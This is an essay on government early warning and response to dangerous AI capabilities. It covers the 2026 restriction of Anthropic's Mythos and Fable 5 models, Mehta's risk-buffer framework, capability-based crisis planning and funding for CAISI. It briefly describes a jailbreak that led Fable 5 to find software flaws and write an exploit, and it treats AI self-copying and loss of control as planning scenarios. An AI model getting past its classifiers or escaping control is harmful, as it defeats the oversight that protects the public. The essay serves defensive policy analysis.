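In spring 2026, as Hersman recounts, Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its Mythos model too dangerous for a general release. Although no law required it to limit access, the company set up Project Glasswing so that selected defenders could use the model before anyone else.

The government was meanwhile trying to write rules. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, but its voluntary testing framework was not due until 1 August.

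Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June, before the framework was in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for harmful hacking help. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped its staff test these safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

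At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The letter gave no specific reason, and the two sides' accounts differ. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. This reportedly made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

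Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as much less serious. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

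Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which he reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to expand early access for government testers, report significant jailbreaks promptly and provide computing power for joint research.

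### Was the government right to act?

If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although CyberScoop reported much the same about older and open models. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence for its side.

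A short restriction while CAISI checked the bypass would still have been defensible. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities underneath its safeguards, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who learned of the bypass three days after the launch could not know whether worse ones would follow. Intelligence about China, if the government had any, might have added to the worry.

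But the government restricted the models before it had settled how serious the finding was. Anthropic said in a statement on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have done a basic check of that claim over a weekend.

Acting first also hurt the defenders a warning is supposed to help. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group, including foreign partners. If the pump firm had been a partner, its engineers would have lost their best tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use the older models.

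As a test of early warning, then, the episode was mixed. News of the bypass reached people with the power to act within days, and they acted within hours. What they lacked was an agreed way to judge the news. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to intervene, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

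- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The scores could conflict. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. But it sounds easy to discover, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An average of the four scores might suggest moderate danger, whereas a rule that put most weight on new ability would suggest very little danger. The framework therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, and both governments and companies would have to accept that rule. The framework also covers only jailbreaks, so it would not help officials judge a new ability in a model that nobody had jailbroken.

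OpenAI's experience was similar but less disruptive. On 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to stagger the release. The Center for AI Safety quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" that should not become the long-term default. Customers lost nothing they already had, because the request came before the launch instead of three days after it.

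The promised framework did not make the procedure much clearer to outsiders. When the White House declared the text final on 3 August, it did not disclose even the framework's starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Companies that have seen the framework may now know what would trigger another intervention, but everyone else has to wait, perhaps for the Super Intelligence Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to deliver the report, so it would be due around 1 February 2027.

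### The encryption warning of December 2026

The next big warning went better. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies told the government. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies assessed that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and the White House repeated that assessment the next day.

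Defenders already had a response. Governments had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, and the US standards institute had published replacement methods. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that these "post-quantum" methods already protect about 70% of British internet traffic. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, moved its deadline for switching to them from 2029 to 2027 and aimed to convert most critical systems by the end of March.

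The public messages were less orderly. The NSA described a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately, on the same day that the joint statement said the danger was not immediate. Both can be true, because replacing encryption takes years and Anthropic said its method could not yet support practical attacks. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. An alert should specify who needs to act and by when, or people will take it as either a reason to panic or a reassurance.

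The warning also came too late for some data. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could. Better encryption protects future messages but not copies that adversaries have already made.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment lets officials or companies settle the trigger and the response at a calmer time, before the capability appears. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that Holden Karnofsky first proposed such commitments with nation-states in mind, although AI developers are the ones that have adopted them.

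For the pump case, a government might write this rule. If CAISI confirms that a model can find at least fifteen of the forty flaws, CISA will brief the exposed software firms within two days, and the developer will let only approved defenders use the model. This restriction will end when the utilities have installed the repair, or after 120 days unless an official gives written reasons for extending it. In June 2026, no public rule set out when the government would restrict a model or what would end the restriction, and Anthropic had to learn both by negotiation.

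Companies' commitments are less dependable than a law because a company can rewrite them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced those commitments with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports", according to Mehta. *Capability-Based Planning* adds that the policy now makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

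A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and a less careful rival may take the lead. But the original promise was meant for exactly the situation in which pausing would hurt the company. A government that relied on the promise as part of its warning system would have lost that part after a single revision.

Anthropic restricted Mythos in the spring, after it had dropped the pledge, so a developer that weakens its written commitments doesn't always act less cautiously. But restricting a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, since the company can keep training new models and supplying selected partners. The Mythos release is therefore little evidence of whether any developer would stop training.

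Governments would also have to do more than copy the companies' thresholds. *Capability-Based Planning* points out that these differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Even with agreed thresholds, governments would have to verify the finding, compel action where necessary and repair any damage. Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union were all written on the assumption that whoever receives the reports can do this.

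### Safety buffers borrowed from banking

Mehta's system, published in July 2026, adjusts a model's restrictions to its measured risk instead of using a single threshold, which can provoke a fight about whether a model has crossed it. Regulators similarly require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. The system covers models that developers use internally, and has two layers. Layer A extends the finder, coordinator and defender design from 2024, and gives each group of defenders a playbook for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. Layer B sets the restrictions, which Mehta calls buffers, using three measures. The first two are ECAR (training computation × autonomy × reach) and cumulative red-team hours (the weighted count of testing). The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows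 policy and limits its tool use when testers put it under pressure.

Mehta works through an invented case in which about 400 researchers inside a company use a model called Model X. The model has broad access to tools and a persistent memory, and it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. All the limits in the example are illustrative.

Training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Evaluators put the model's autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85, and reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper figures to make secrecy costly:

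ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ and requires at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X falls short of that requirement despite 1,680 hours of actual work.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
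| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable during long tasks. The company would have to isolate the model from most outside systems, disconnect it from the software pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. Independent testers would then evaluate the model again.

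Mehta attributes the strict tier to partial disclosure, but the more specific cause seems to be uncertainty about reach. If the company disclosed everything about the tools and autonomy turned out to be exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just inside the strict tier. If reach turned out to be exactly 0.15, the estimate would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ even with autonomy at 0.85. The company's best way to leave the strict tier would be to show that Model X cannot affect many other systems, perhaps by permanently cutting the pipeline link.

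In the example, Model X needs another 412 weighted hours of testing. With its current access, the government institute would have to work 1,030 hours, which would take ten people working 40 hours a week about two and a half weeks. With full access, they could finish in about a week. The separate requirement for independent evaluation matters because company staff could reach the 1,000-hour threshold alone if they worked enough hours. Mehta would also discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

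The system would set basic restrictions according to the trend in recent measurements, but a model that suddenly crossed a danger threshold agreed beforehand could face tighter ones at once. Restrictions would loosen when progress slowed, and Mehta hopes this would help the system survive changes of government.

Mehta measures a model's autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry, which could weaken the approach. If one developer released a much more autonomous model, other models' scores would fall even though they had become no safer. A fixed scale would avoid this, though regulators would have to keep extending it.

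### Where the banking analogy breaks

Mehta acknowledges that AI differs from banking in several ways. An auditor can check whether a bank's assets and liabilities balance, but there are no equivalent accounts for an AI model's capability. A bank's trading partners constantly reassess its risk and charge it accordingly, whereas no market does this for AI laboratories. Credit cycles last years, while AI capabilities can surge within weeks, so supervisors have much less time to think. A central bank can lend money to a bank whose buffers fail, but nobody has a comparable rescue for a misaligned model that has already spread.

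Companies can also game such measures, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators therefore ruled that a bank's internal estimate of its risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing both the company's score and the standard one, and auditing companies, with penalties for misreporting.

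The harshest objection, as Mehta summarises it, is that the system could import "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make bank regulation work. Mehta replies that regulators should treat the measures as tools to test and correct through exercises, not as finished measurements. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would be a poor reason to rely on the scores in an emergency, since nobody has yet shown that a model with an ECAR of 6 × 10²⁵ is more dangerous than one at half that.

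The system might have helped before Fable 5's public release in June, while Anthropic was using the model internally, by giving the company and the government a shared record of the model's reach and testing. It would not have governed the release itself, because it starts with internal models.

### Building responses that work in many scenarios

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, starts from the response instead of the measurement. It objects to what it calls "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for the worst. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic highest from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for one did not allow for spread by people without symptoms and worked badly when Covid-19 arrived. The paper also criticises the country's security risk assessment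 for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away or with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

They suggest asking what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would detect the copying, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the model down, even if they disagree about how likely this scenario is.

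The full method covers 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The researchers varied features of the scenarios, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid choosing only familiar dangers. They defined each capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters decide whether a capability applies to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects.

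The pilot got through only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. With that limitation, it found:

- Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before a crisis.
- Existing institutions could absorb some of the response to biological and cyber threats, but much less of the response to loss of control or concentration of power.
- In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response.
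- Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose.

The ranking changed when the researchers counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright. Containing a deployed model then qualified in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions in just 4%. The June order was an attempt at containment, and the government managed it in an evening because Anthropic complied. Even with the company's compliance, an export-control order would have been little use against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

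These results are too limited to set budgets or even a firm order of priorities. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without surveying other experts, and judged what a generic competent government could do instead of auditing a real one. The encryption warning supports their broader argument better than the ratings do, because preparations for quantum computers turned out to be useful against a danger from AI. The argument also fits the Mythos episode, in which the government could stop a model but had not agreed with companies on how to judge one.

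Governments can follow two of the paper's recommendations cheaply and without waiting for better data. They can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check that its staff know whom to call at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. The paper cites a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, which found that officials built such networks during each crisis rather than beforehand.

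The method does not cover when to use or expand a capability, which its researchers accept is a real limit. It might lead a government to keep a team ready to shut down a model running on rented computers. The team would still need someone to tell it that a model had escaped, and preferably to warn it that the next model might escape.

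## What would it cost, and who would pay?

Most published estimates of what early warning would cost the United States are budgets for CAISI, because it already does much of the testing. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of the budget of UK AISI, the centre's British counterpart, which implies that UK AISI has roughly $80 million.

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. It reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, recommends between $50 million and $100 million. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes $59.2 million and 100 staff. Any of these amounts would bring CAISI's budget somewhere near that of its British counterpart.

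IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's ratio. The American federal budget is about four times the British one, so $80 million in Britain corresponds to between $300 million and $400 million in the United States. IFP's estimate looks too high unless it used a much higher figure for British spending.

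### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI and estimated how many people each would need. It interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. It assumed everyone would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied that by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which comes to about $351,000 a year per employee.

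IFP adds 10% to the payroll for other overheads. On top of that sum, it adds another 10% for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

184 × $351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

In the table, the amounts marked "about" follow from these percentages and staff numbers, and the others are IFP's own.

| Part of the budget | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
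| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | About $12.6 million |
| Other overheads | About $6.5 million |
| Outside contracts and grants | About $7.1 million |
| Computing | About $5.7 million |
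| Total | About $84 million |

Everything in this budget scales with the payroll, so the total depends heavily on the assumed salary. IFP accepts that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. If 30 of the 184 posts cost twice as much as it assumed, the total would rise to about $98 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that evaluation experts can easily earn more in the private sector and that he hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty".

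Egan and colleagues assume almost the same cost per person, $342,000, but a much smaller staff. They set aside $20 million, about a third of their budget, for contracts, grants, events and travel. IFP sets aside about 8% of its budget for contracts and grants. Contracts would let the centre start sooner, since it would not have to recruit every specialist itself. But it would rely more on private evaluators, many of whom also work for the developers.

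IFP also priced a limited version of the centre at $26 million. This version would keep most of the detection work, including the main tests of new American and foreign models for risks from cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But it could do much less alerting, because it would have little capacity to steer intelligence gathering or to help set up the planned centre through which infrastructure operators would share information about AI threats.

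### Which costs grow as models improve?

| Cost | IFP's $84 million | Egan and colleagues' $59.2 million | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist and other staff | About $64.6 million | $34.2 million | With industry pay and the number of models to test |
| Test development | $24.6 million, included in staff | No separate line | Quickly, if testers have to keep writing longer tasks |
| Computing | About $5.7 million | $5 million | Quickly, as test runs get longer |
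| Secure facilities | No separate line | No separate line | In steps, when larger models need more chips |
| Laboratory trials of uplift | No separate line | No separate line | With each generation of models that needs a new trial |
| Reporting systems | No separate line | No separate line | With the number of developers and reports |

Test development may not need fewer people over time, because new models can make existing tests too easy. In 2026, the strongest models became too capable for METR's tasks and completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. IFP expects staffing needs to fall, on the grounds that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update.

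Replacing such tests is expensive if people have to attempt every task to establish how long it takes. If three people each spend 64 hours on a task, their time costs about $34,000, at IFP's cost per employee and 2,000 working hours a year. A hundred such tasks would cost $3.4 million. If the tasks had to double in length every 4.7 months to keep up with the models, a new set a year later would cost about $20 million. Testers could use fewer tasks or stop timing people, but their results would be harder to interpret.

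Computing costs could rise in a similar way. Models did better when UK AISI let them process 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million. At the same price per token, a fixed budget would pay for a tenth as many attempts. Prices fall mostly for older models, but a warning system has to test the newest ones.

The Federation of American Scientists suggested 128 to 512 advanced chips for a secure testing facility. If each chip and its supporting equipment cost $40,000, the total would be between $5 million and $20 million, and the centre would have to replace the chips every few years. A building that could keep out a hostile state's spies would cost extra, possibly more than the chips and equipment.

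The centre would probably have to fund laboratory trials by awarding contracts and grants. A trial needs laboratory space, supervisors and dozens of volunteers for months, and its results go out of date.

Handling reports would be cheap by comparison. If a coordinator received 1,000 reports a year, the upper estimate, and spent two working days on each, it would need about nine people, at a cost of $3.2 million. Software and secure communications would cost extra. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill under which NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for reporting AI flaws. That could supply part of the system, but a database alone would not get an urgent finding to the right people.

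### Ten, fifteen or twenty million?

Going from $10 million to $84 million would be more than an eightfold increase, but some accounts of the plan call it fourfold, probably because they also count a loan. IFP explains that CAISI received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. IFP adds half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation for 2026, which makes an operating budget of $15 million. The $84 million is 5.6 times that. Adding the whole loan to a single year gives $20 million, and $84 million is 4.2 times that.

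The loan is also an unreliable baseline because NIST has to pay it back. Egan and colleagues write that agencies usually repay the fund in full over five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60% of the money and repaid 20%. It was unclear which account the repayments came from, so some may have come from the centre's own $10 million.

The loan period ended with fiscal year 2026, on 30 September. Unless some of the loan is left over, a budget frozen at $10 million would give the centre a third less to spend than it had in 2026, even before repayments.

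### Where the money stands in Congress

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorising law establishes the agency, describes its work and usually states how much money Congress may give it. A separate appropriation then provides the money, generally for one year, and lawmakers can provide less than the authorised amount or nothing. Congress can also skip the authorising step, as it has with CAISI, which has received appropriations since fiscal year 2024 although no law establishes it.

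On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to delay the bill over the amount.

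The House Science Committee's record lists two more withdrawn amendments about resources. One would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as its work required, and the other dealt with reimbursing loans. The committee added no money, but it accepted amendments that gave the centre more work, including developing standards for AI agents and assessing trends in automated AI research.

FedScoop reported that at the July hearing Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, and Obernolte predicted that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported his amendment. The Senate's own bill, the Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on the centre. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027.

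Neither would provide any money in any case. The centre's appropriations have hardly moved, whatever presidents have asked for:

| Fiscal year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $50 million, requested by President Biden | $10 million, because Congress extended the previous year's budget |
| 2026 | $6 million, proposed in the Senate | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $27 million, requested by President Trump | Undecided |

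The figure for the 2025 request comes from the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), and the figure for the Senate's 2026 proposal comes from Egan and colleagues. The final 2026 figure comes from the statement that accompanied the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The statement directs at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI but only "up to" $10 million to efforts through the centre, so NIST could lawfully have spent less than $10 million on those efforts.

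According to IFP, the $27 million request for 2027 consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for testing advanced models, examining Chinese ones and assessing AI progress. The administration wrote it before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. The request would pay for little more than IFP's limited version of the centre.

The House Appropriations Committee took up its 2027 bill on 13 May. The bill would give NIST about $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. Neither version is final, and the two chambers still have to agree on the centre's share, which in 2026 appeared in the statement accompanying the law.

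Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October with no regular spending bills in place. A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to congressional researchers cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, the centre would have about $2 million for those ten weeks, compared with $5.3 million under the president's request. A senior Senate Democrat said in late November that Congress had yet to settle the overall totals, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

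### Who could pay?

The ratings below are an editorial judgement, and the reasons follow.

| Source of money | Stability | Influence for the payer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Low | Congress and the president can cut the budget after an unwelcome finding | Bureau of Industry and Security: $414.2 million proposed for 2027 |
| Multi-year funds | Medium | The same, but a cut takes longer to have an effect | International Trade Administration: $102 million usable until September 2028 |
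| Fees or levies on developers | High with a fixed levy, low with fines | Strong if companies negotiate the rate or pay for each test | International Trade Administration: $12 million from fees; Crime Victims Fund: $1.95 billion |
| Donated computing and model access | Low | Strong, because companies choose what to offer and when | Developers' voluntary agreements with CAISI |
| Philanthropy | Low | Donors choose which projects to support | Foundations that support federal health agencies |

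Annual appropriations fund most agencies, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the same department. The bureau's figure in the table, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, is about five times what IFP wants for CAISI. Elected politicians are accountable for the money, which suits a body that handles national secrets. But the centre has to justify its budget every year, and an engineer with an offer from an AI company may not wait for a budget deal.

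The administration could also move money without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of a research account worth roughly $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. The account may shrink, though. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report that the House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, not counting local projects. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which could pay for secure computers but is badly suited to salaries.

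Multi-year funding would protect CAISI from stopgap budgets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft bill, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it spend $102 million of that until September 2028. With similar terms, CAISI could promise a specialist two years of work even during a budget dispute.

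Congress can still take such money back. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, the fund that lent CAISI its $10 million got $100 million in 2018, $25 million a year for the next three years and another $1 billion in 2021. Congress added $50 million in 2023, then cancelled $100 million in 2024. Both chambers now propose $5 million for 2027. The fund has also tightened its repayment rules since 2024, so CAISI could not count on another loan on the same terms.

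A levy on developers would be small relative to their spending. Egan and colleagues cite forecasts that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. A levy of about 26 cents on every $1,000 of that would raise $84 million. How the levy is charged matters more than the rate, because companies that paid for each test would have a reason to ask for fewer, and the centre would start to treat them as customers. A levy on revenue or computing power would be the same whether or not a company's models passed.

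Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees for reviewing new medicines. The fees helped it hire reviewers and work faster. But Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If AI developers negotiated with their tester in the same way, they could press for quicker tests or narrower reports. To avoid this, Congress could set the centre's budget separately and have the Treasury collect the levy, so that no company could withhold money from its tester. Taxpayers would still have to pay for tests of foreign open-weight models, whose developers an American levy mostly couldn't reach.

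Fines would be a worse source of funding because a warning system that relied on them would have the least money when developers were obeying the rules, even if their models were improving rapidly. The Crime Victims Fund, which depends on fines and penalties from federal cases, is due to provide $1.95 billion in 2027, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses concern about the fund's ability to keep supporting victims in future years.

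Developers already donate access to unreleased models, which would be hard to buy, and Anthropic has also promised computing power for joint research. The agency that runs American crash tests buys its cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't send it a specially prepared one. CAISI can do the same with models on public sale, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. If donated computing means running the tests on the developer's own machines, the company may see the questions and could train later models on them.

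Philanthropy could pay for supplementary work. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a non-profit foundation to raise money for NIST from companies, charities and others. IFP thinks the foundation could fund fellowships and partnerships but says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. Congress set up similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the 1990s.

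Such a foundation could also let AI companies fund the body that tests their models. The simplest safeguard would be to bar developers from funding CAISI's evaluations through it, while letting them support training programmes that do not affect test results. Donors with no commercial interest can still influence which questions get attention. Philanthropists already fund some of the work in this debate. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, supported the report by Egan and colleagues. The Center for a New American Security says it keeps sole editorial control over its work, and it names its donors every year. A NIST foundation could also name its donors every year at almost no cost.

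## Is the spending low-risk compared with its benefit?

Running CAISI for ten years at IFP's proposed budget would cost $840 million. Supporters argue that this is a small, capped cost, because Congress sets the amount and can end the funding, whereas a catastrophe involving AI could cost more than a thousand times as much. They also argue that the testers' findings would be useful even if the worst dangers never appear, and that monitoring AI development doesn't commit anyone to restricting it.

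The cap covers the monitoring office but not all the costs of responding to a warning. IFP describes $84 million a year as a minimum, and expects that managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more. In the pump case, the software firm and the utilities would pay for the repair, and a false alarm could cost them just as much.

### Five tests for a low-regret policy

A low-regret policy costs little, or pays off in other ways, even if the feared risk never materialises. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply the label to IFP's proposals, including the larger CAISI budget. They want governments to be able to slow, or "pace", automated AI research if it becomes dangerous. But they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They therefore say that any measure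 taken now should:

1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

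IFP wrote these tests for policies on automated AI research, so applying them to a broader warning system takes some judgement. The system does best on the test of whether it would still be useful if the feared risk never materialises. Testers who can measure hacking ability can also tell officials how good foreign models are and which AI products are safe to buy. The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 also needed expert assessment, although they had nothing to do with AI systems escaping control.

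Whether a warning system slows the spread of AI depends on when testing happens. Government tests that run alongside a company's own need not delay a release, but the review in the American AI Security Act could hold one up for 60 days. Frazier (2026) argues in *The End of the AI Binary* that better testing would get safe models to the public sooner, because officials could tell them from dangerous ones. Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas and is a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, so he is not an obvious ally of regulators.

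To stay focused on serious and irreversible harms, the system has to limit what it collects. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons clearly qualify. Some of the information IFP wants companies to disclose voluntarily, such as the data they train on, is less closely connected to severe harm.

A voluntary scheme could easily disadvantage cautious companies, because a developer that reports a bad result attracts scrutiny that a less careful rival avoids. Requiring every leading American developer to run the same tests would solve this within the United States, but foreign rivals still wouldn't have to run them.

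The risk of misuse is the hardest to judge in advance. It depends more on which powers the office receives and who controls it than on the budget.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI go much further, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building up their ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI may bring a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that governments will have to oversee these systems to some extent because they will have military uses, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the need is obvious.

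Winter and Bullock argue that, if all this is true, governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on keeping their options open and should worry only about harm to innovation. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure, because a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

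That last step depends on the size of the effect. A thousandfold return on $84 million is $84 billion. If the chance of success is 5%, success has to be worth $1.68 trillion to give that expected return. A measure that noticeably improved the outcome of a new industrial revolution might be worth that much, but "some positive impact" could also mean a much smaller effect, such as a slightly better-informed congressional hearing.

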